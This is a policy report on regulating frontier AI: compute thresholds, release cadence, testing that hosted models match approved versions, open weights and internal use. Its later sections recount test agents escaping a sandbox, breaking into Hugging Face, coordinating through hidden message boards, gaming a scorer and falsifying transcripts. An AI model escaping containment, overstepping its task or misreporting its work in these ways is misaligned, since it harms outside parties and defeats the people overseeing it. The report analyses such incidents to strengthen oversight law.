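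A little retraining can also remove safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues got past the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Even fine-tuning the 500-billion-parameter model above on 10 million tokens would take only 3 × 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of its original training compute, so no plausible compute threshold would catch it.

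*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how changes in the industry's methods have made compute a weaker measure. Developers once used about 99 percent of training compute in the main run. For reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, observers estimate that 10 to 20 percent goes to later training. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many leading models at coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold.

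Total training compute is also becoming harder to calculate. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should count the compute it used to generate artificial training data, repeat a failed run, or try a technique that brought no improvement. If a model could keep learning while customers used it, every conversation might count as training. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently and disagree about whether a model was covered.

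Testers can allow for some of these gains in advance. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the EU Code requires tests to match the abilities of likely misusers, for example by adapting the model's tools, fine-tuning and computation. If testers have already given a model the best available harness, it does not need another test when its developer later offers customers a weaker one, but it does when someone builds a better one.

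### Five releases in 111 days

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how much work each trigger could create. The company released five Claude models between 9 June and 28 September, not counting models with restricted access. The last column gives the latest date a 30-day review could have started without delaying the release.

| Model | Release | Days since previous release | Start of a 30-day review |
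|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | | 10 May |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 | 24 June |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 39 | 2 August |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 | 23 August |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 6 | 29 August |

If every regime had been in force and had covered all five models, and if each release had counted as a new or substantially modified model, roughly the following filings would have been due between the first release and the last.

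| Design | Filings or reviews | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Registry proposal | 5 reports, of which 1 to 5 are full entries | How the company groups its models, and whether they exceed the 20 percent margin |
| China's filing system | 1 to 5 filings | Whether officials see new models or updates to a filed service |
| EU notification | 1 to 5 notices, some of them before June | How many models came from separate main training runs |
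| EU Code of Practice | 5 new or updated model reports | Whether each release materially changed the risk |
| State transparency reports | 5, if the same documents serve all three states | How each company defines a substantial modification |
| New York registration | None | The company would already be on the register |
| Withdrawn US reporting rule | 1 quarterly notice | The notice due on 15 July would cover all planned training |
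| FRONTIER Act verification | 0 or 1 assessment report | The verifier must report at least every six months |
| American AI Security Act | 5 reviews | Nothing, on these assumptions |

The number of full entries could vary most under the registry proposal because it depends on how a company groups its models into families. If Anthropic had put all five models in one family and none had exceeded the earlier versions by 20 percent, it would have filed one full entry and only the names of the other four models. McKernon and colleagues would also require a full entry if a version reached a set score on a test of dangerous capability, such as 80 percent on a test of whether a model can copy itself. That rule would catch a dangerous small model, but it needs reliable tests.

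None of the six-month updates under the EU Code would have come due. Fable 5's update would have been due in December, three months after Fable 5.1 replaced it. When releases are this frequent, fixed deadlines mainly affect old models that people still use.

The reviews would have been much harder to manage than the reports. Officials would have had at least two models under review at once from 23 August to 22 September, and three from 29 August to 1 September. If every review had taken the full 60 days, three would have overlapped from 30 July to 1 September.

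A single team that took 30 days to review each model would have had 150 days of work to do in 141 days. It would have finished Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 1 October, nine days after the latter's planned release. It would have finished Sonnet 5.5 on 31 October, but the 60-day limit for that model would have ended on 28 October, so Anthropic could have released it three days before the review was complete.

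All this work would have come from one company. Developers would respond by submitting models earlier, combining several updates into one release, or calling some updates minor. Combining updates would mean fewer reviews but could delay security fixes. A review law should therefore let a developer strengthen its safeguards immediately and tell officials afterwards.

### Whether customers get the version that officials tested

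Even a perfect rule for when to re-register or retest a model is of little use if a company can test one version and serve another. Outsiders cannot look inside a hosted model, but they can check it remotely in two main ways.

One method is to send the same questions many times to a saved copy of the assessed model and to the public service. Models choose their words partly at random, so the tester compares how often each kind of answer appears and calculates whether chance could explain any difference.

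*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to companies that offered Meta's Llama models over the internet. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run the originals themselves. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the original models. A company might cause such a difference without intending to deceive anyone, for example by compressing a model to save money.

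Small differences between the assessed model and the public version take many more answers to detect than large ones. Suppose the assessed model refuses a certain request 70 percent of the time and the public version refuses it 60 percent of the time. A tester needs about 360 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the public version instead refuses 69 percent of the time, the tester needs about 33,000 from each. A change that appears only when a prompt contains a secret phrase might never show up in testing.

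The method also does not reliably distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones. In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 percent in three months. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The earlier version usually answered "prime" and the later one usually answered "not prime", so the test showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of ability.

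A dishonest provider could also recognise the tester's questions and send them to the approved version. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while the tests ran. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and questions that resemble normal use.

The other method is attestation. Before release, an authority records a hash of the assessed model, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The provider then runs the model on chips with a protected area. The chip calculates the hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a secret key, so an outsider can check that the hash matches the authority's record without seeing the weights.

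Attestation can detect a change too small for any statistical test. But it can't show whether the change matters, because correcting one parameter and retraining the whole model both produce a different hash. If the hash covers only the weights, a provider can also change the standing instructions, filters and tools and still pass. And a provider with thousands of servers could attest to some of them and send customers to others, so each customer's connection needs its own proof.

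The provider also owns the building where the chips run, so it has opportunities to tamper with them. In October 2025, the academic paper *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract such secret keys with equipment costing less than $1,000, and then forge the proof. Inspectors would therefore need to check the premises as well.

The two methods work better together because attestation can prove that nothing in a defined system has changed, and statistical tests can check for differences in the parts attestation does not cover. Both require the developer to keep a copy of every assessed version, which none of the American state laws expressly requires.

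### Three ways to avoid constant reapproval

Medical regulators have already dealt with software that changes after approval. The FDA lets a manufacturer of AI software submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the manufacturer will develop and test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

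Suppose an AI program looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans. The plan could let its maker retrain it every three months on scans from more hospitals, but release an update only if it still found at least 95 percent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans.

An AI developer could similarly ask for approval to add languages, fix safeguards or retrain a model on new programming examples. It would promise to repeat agreed tests of hacking and biological knowledge after each change, and to submit the model for a full review if a score rose above a limit. This would remove many routine reviews and let officials spend more time on major releases.

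The plan works for the stroke program because the program has one purpose and doctors can check its answers. A general-purpose model may gain an ability that nobody thought to test, so a plan based on known dangers could allow an update that creates a new danger. Change plans therefore suit small updates much better than new generations of models. An authority could limit each plan to six months and exclude updates that add new tools or involve large amounts of training.

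Vehicle regulation focuses more on the manufacturer's update process. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and many other countries apply, a carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for the system it uses to manage software updates. Before each update, it must determine whether the change affects anything the authorities approved, such as the brakes or steering. If so, it may need an extended or new approval, which it would not need for an update to the music player.

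The rules also use an identification number for software that matters to a vehicle's approval. The manufacturer changes the number when an update affects the approval, and an inspector can read it through a standard connection. A similar number for AI would have to cover the weights, instructions, tools and safeguards. An incident report could then identify the exact version of a hosted model, even if the provider had changed it overnight.

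These rules would be fairly easy to adapt, because developers already keep records of the versions they run. Deciding which changes affect safety would be harder. A carmaker can check a brake update against established technical standards, but an AI developer has no equivalent standard for persuasion or loss of control. Certifying the developer's update process could give false confidence if its tests were poor.

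Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. They propose that duties begin when a developer's annual spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Those firms would remain covered however often they changed their models, and nobody would have to decide whether a new version was the same model. Rules could also cover risks not tied to any one model, such as an employee stealing research secrets or sabotaging safety systems.

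This would work very well for registration, security and inspectors' access. The company would have one registration and one set of officials who knew its staff and methods, even with five releases in 111 days. Those officials could see a new harness or a plan for further training before release, without waiting for a legal trigger.

The main objection to a spending threshold is that spending, like compute, measures inputs. A company could spend heavily on harmless products, while a rival that spent little copied a dangerous ability from a larger model. A spending threshold would also do little about a small firm that removed the safeguards from an open model. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly accept this, since they want to reduce the role of model-based rules instead of abolishing them. The American state laws already combine model-based rules with company-based ones. Any developer of a model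 above the compute threshold must publish transparency reports and report incidents, and those above the revenue threshold have further duties. This spares smaller developers the further duties, but the difficulties of measuring compute remain.

Regulating the company cannot replace tests of particular versions, because a company with good procedures can still release a dangerous model. Company regulation works best alongside version numbers like those in the vehicle rules and change plans like the FDA's. The company would register once and report each version by number. It could make small updates under an approved plan, but would need a new test for a new model generation, a major new tool or a result above an agreed limit. Officials would still have to check some of the updates the company called small, preferably without telling it which ones.

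## Hosted services, open weights, restricted release and in-house use

Version numbers and plans for approved changes depend on the developer still controlling the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can change the model. A company that uses a model only in-house keeps full control of it, but outsiders may not know that the model exists.

| Form of use | What an authority can see | Who can correct a fault | Main regimes that apply |
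|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The model's answers, through an ordinary account; anything more needs consent or a legal power | The provider, for everyone at once | China's filing system, EU duties, state transparency reports, US export controls |
| Open weights | The whole model, but not who runs it or how they have changed it | Each person who holds a copy | EU duties, with an exemption for some models; state transparency reports; in China, filing by whoever runs a public service |
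| Restricted release | Little, unless the developer grants access or the law requires it | The developer | State transparency reports, EU duties if the company supplies the model there, the voluntary US scheme |
| Internal use | What the developer reports | The developer, if it notices the fault | California's summaries of internal risk, and New York's from 2027; parts of the EU Code of Practice |

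### Hosted services

A hosted service gives an authority the most chances to correct a mistake. The provider can close an account, add a filter, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model. Officials can accept some uncertainty in tests before release because they can act on what they learn later.

But withdrawal also cuts off honest users. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June 2026, a hospital that had built its note-taking tool on the model would have lost it on a Friday night. A provider that keeps its previous version ready can reduce this disruption, as long as the older version doesn't have the same fault.

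### Open weights

An authority can download an open-weight model and test it thoroughly without asking anyone. If testers find a fault, the developer can publish a corrected version, and sites such as Hugging Face can remove the old one. But existing copies will keep working, and the people most likely to misuse them have no reason to switch.

Tests therefore have to come before publication and cover what others are likely to do to the model. Testing the developer's own safeguards is not enough, because a little retraining can remove them. In a better test, a skilled team gets the weights, a budget and several weeks. The team removes the safeguards, trains the model further in hacking or biology, connects it to the best available tools and measures what it can do. The budget should match what a plausible attacker could spend. If a criminal group could spend $100,000 on computing, a test that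 allowed only $1,000 would be too weak.

Even a good test covers only the methods that exist at the time, while open weights may circulate for years. Suppose officials consider a model too dangerous if it can complete 50 percent of a set of simulated attacks, and the modified model completes 45 percent. They could let a company host that model and test it again in three months. That margin is too small for releasing the weights, because better tools could later push the model over the limit, and nobody could withdraw it.

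There are good reasons not to make these tests so expensive that companies stop publishing weights. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and no provider can switch the model off. Outside researchers can also use published weights to check hosted services, as Gao and colleagues did with Llama.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act exempts providers of some open models from writing technical documentation for the authorities and a guide for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and share the model. A licence that permits only research does not qualify.

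The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. This makes sense because people can study the published weights but can't easily tell from them which books or websites the developer used.

The exemption for open models does not apply to those with systemic risk. A laboratory that trained an open model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would normally qualify. If it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the Act would presume systemic risk, and the laboratory would lose the exemption and take on the stricter duties. Reporting serious incidents would be especially difficult because strangers would run the model on their own computers.

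Because this limit depends mainly on compute, a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking can keep the exemption until the Commission designates it. By then, people may have downloaded thousands of copies, and new duties for the developer would not affect those copies. To prevent this, the Commission would need to find the model before publication, but a provider below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission.

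### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers the same model with different safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for selected organisations. OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September 2026. Astra's public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group can use the strongest cyber functions.

A register of models would have one entry for Fable and Mythos, and a register of systems would have two. A single entry could mislead a bank about which safeguards it was buying. Two unconnected entries would hide that someone who gets past Fable's safeguards may obtain what Mythos offers, as reportedly happened with the previous pair in June. The best solution is one entry for the model, with a separate line for each version listing its safeguards and the kinds of people who can use it. When OpenAI gave more organisations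 access to Astra's cyber functions, it would update the relevant line in Astra's entry, even though the weights had not changed.

Testers should measure capabilities on the least restricted version, or on one with no safeguards, and test the safeguards of every version that people can use. If they tested only Fable and it refused 98 percent of hacking requests, they would not know how much damage the other 2 percent could do. If they tested only Mythos, they would overestimate what an ordinary user can get.

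The restriction on who can use Mythos is also a safeguard, so it needs testing. A stolen password for a Mythos account could be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak for Fable. Officials should ask how the company checks its customers, monitors their accounts and responds to theft.

Restricting a model's release does not exempt its developer from the California and New York laws. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that both states define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A bank that gets early access is a third party, so the developer must publish its transparency report by the time the bank gets access, even if the model is not yet available to the public.

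### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The best-documented harm from a model in internal use began in OpenAI's own tests. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, published a separate investigation with help from Redwood Research.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a given flaw and retrieve some data, known as a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such activity to measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. But the agents could all fetch software from the same internal server, which ran Artifactory.

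According to OpenAI, the trouble began during training in May, when an agent could not complete a spreadsheet task without files from the internet. It tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory, but it left a file on the server. Days later, other agents began leaving notes for each other there, and more serious warning signs followed.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
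|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of the notes and internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working | Took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests |
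| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet through another flaw and found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | Did not detect the escape |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | Investigated an alert and found the connection to Hugging Face |

The break-in began when an agent uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face. The agent had designed the dataset so that the company's server, while processing it, would open its own private files and return the contents, which included credentials for internal systems. Agents then found a way to run commands on the servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

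Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI identified its agents' role on 20 July, 55 days after agents had first used Artifactory to reach the internet, and announced it a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

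Two models took part in the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, played a smaller role and ran without its usual safeguards. The main attacker was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not give them the flag. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating.

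METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and that they recognised the attack was outside their task. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small.

The METR team worked at OpenAI for six days and read more than 1,000 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR did not examine how OpenAI had handled the earlier alerts, so that part relies on OpenAI's own account, which is fairly credible because it makes the company look bad.

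### Which duties would have covered the breach

A duty that began with public release would have come too late, because the main attacker had no release date.

| Duty or proposal | Would it have covered the breach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Registry proposal, China's filing system | No | They apply to models or services for outside users |
| US reporting rule withdrawn in 2025 | In part | It covered large training runs and test results, but had no rule for urgent incident reports |
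| California's incident reports | Probably not | Nobody was hurt |
| California's summaries of internal risk | In part | They contain only risks that the company has assessed |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that signed it | Incident reporting covers a model's whole life |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | It counts a loss of control even if nobody is hurt |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | It excludes structured testing |
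| OpenAI's proposed change to California's law | Yes | It covers models in training or under test |

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the gap in its coverage a mistake. The law's clause on deceptive models might have applied, because some agents falsified their transcripts and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not of deception. But OpenAI could argue that the agents made only small changes and were trying to fool an automated scorer.

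The summaries of internal risk would probably not have warned the state in time, because the leaders responsible for incident response could not have reported the message board. OpenAI says that in early July they did not know about it or understand its significance.

The strongest existing duty came from the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Kwon and Casper note that the Code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. If the dispute over models under test went to court, the Commission would have a stronger case on GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a commercial version, than on the research model.

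The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a narrower definition, which covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Fox News concludes that the breach would probably not qualify, because the models were in such a test. The sponsor's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its role, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

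A court could reasonably decide that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the agents were still working on their test tasks.

The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government might therefore have had power over GPT-5.6 Sol but not over the main attacker. Congress could solve both problems by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment and by covering every model from a qualifying company.

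OpenAI has asked California for a broader law, though it previously opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This closely describes the Hugging Face breach but may be too narrow, since it might not cover an agent that shut down a water company's pumps without reading any confidential information.

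### Gaps in the rules for internal use

Before the breach, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them, "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. California and New York define the word too narrowly for that reading but have separate rules for internal use.

Kwon and Casper point out that both states tell large developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't define the word. Only a few employees used OpenAI's research model, yet the tests that involved it and other models launched tens of thousands of agents. A definition based on the number of staff would probably have missed this use, while one based on the amount of computing might have included it.

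Companies can also change internal models faster than they report on them. A company might retrain a model and connect it to new tools every day, but officials would learn nothing until the next quarterly summary, which does not have to include the underlying test data.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. If officials had relied on a quarterly summary covering the period to 31 March, they would have first heard of Mythos Preview at least five weeks after employees began using it, and perhaps only days before the public did.

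Another problem is that officials usually have to know a model exists before they can ask about it. New York's register will not solve this, because it lists companies and not their models. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request a developer's code and weights even for an unreleased model, but its ban on breaking the rules would apply only when the model left the company. In Europe, the detailed model reports under the Code also depend on a model reaching the market.

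Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use. It would cover the model's ability to do harm, any signs that it might do so, and its opportunities to do harm. For OpenAI's research model, the report could have combined the model's hacking scores, the notes agents had left in May and the agents' access to Artifactory. Each might have looked manageable separately, but together they were a good reason to isolate the agents better before testing them.

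Even this could miss a model that nobody is using for work yet. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as a system performing tasks for the company, as distinct from development. A law that copied that definition might exclude an agent that is still being tested, although the Hugging Face agents did their damage during tests. The duty should therefore also apply when a company trains or tests a model that has dangerous abilities, reduced safeguards and any connection to outside systems.

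### Trade secrets and research

Companies have good reasons to worry about reporting unreleased work. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that disclosing how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy. Rivals could also speed up if they learned that the company was using much more of that power internally. Descriptions of its monitoring could help an employee or a model evade it.

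Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only general summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. For example, the public might learn that a company uses a model to write code, while regulators might also learn how long the model works without supervision and what share of its changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Delaney and colleagues similarly propose putting measures against disloyal employees in a confidential annex.

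METR's investigation suggests this can work. The team saw complete transcripts, and its private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct excerpts, and METR paraphrased others. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. But OpenAI had invited the investigators and set the limits of their work, and a company with more to hide might refuse. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

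The burden on research depends mostly on what triggers a report. Developers try many versions of a model, and most are never used for anything important. Requiring a report on each would waste researchers' time and overwhelm officials. Charnock and colleagues suggest updating test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Developers already run many of these tests before a release, so the extra work should be modest for a large company.

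Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could also depend on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. This would exempt most small experiments, but officials would have to trust the company's description. A threshold based on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to verify, although it could include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Using both would be sensible, with the computing threshold set high enough to exclude ordinary experiments.

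Companies have to reveal fewer secrets in urgent incident reports than in regular risk reports. After its agents first reached the internet on 26 May, OpenAI could have told an authority which flaw they had used and what they had tried to reach, without describing how it trained the model. The authority could then have warned other companies that used Artifactory, and might have asked OpenAI to keep its cyber tests offline until it had isolated the agents properly.
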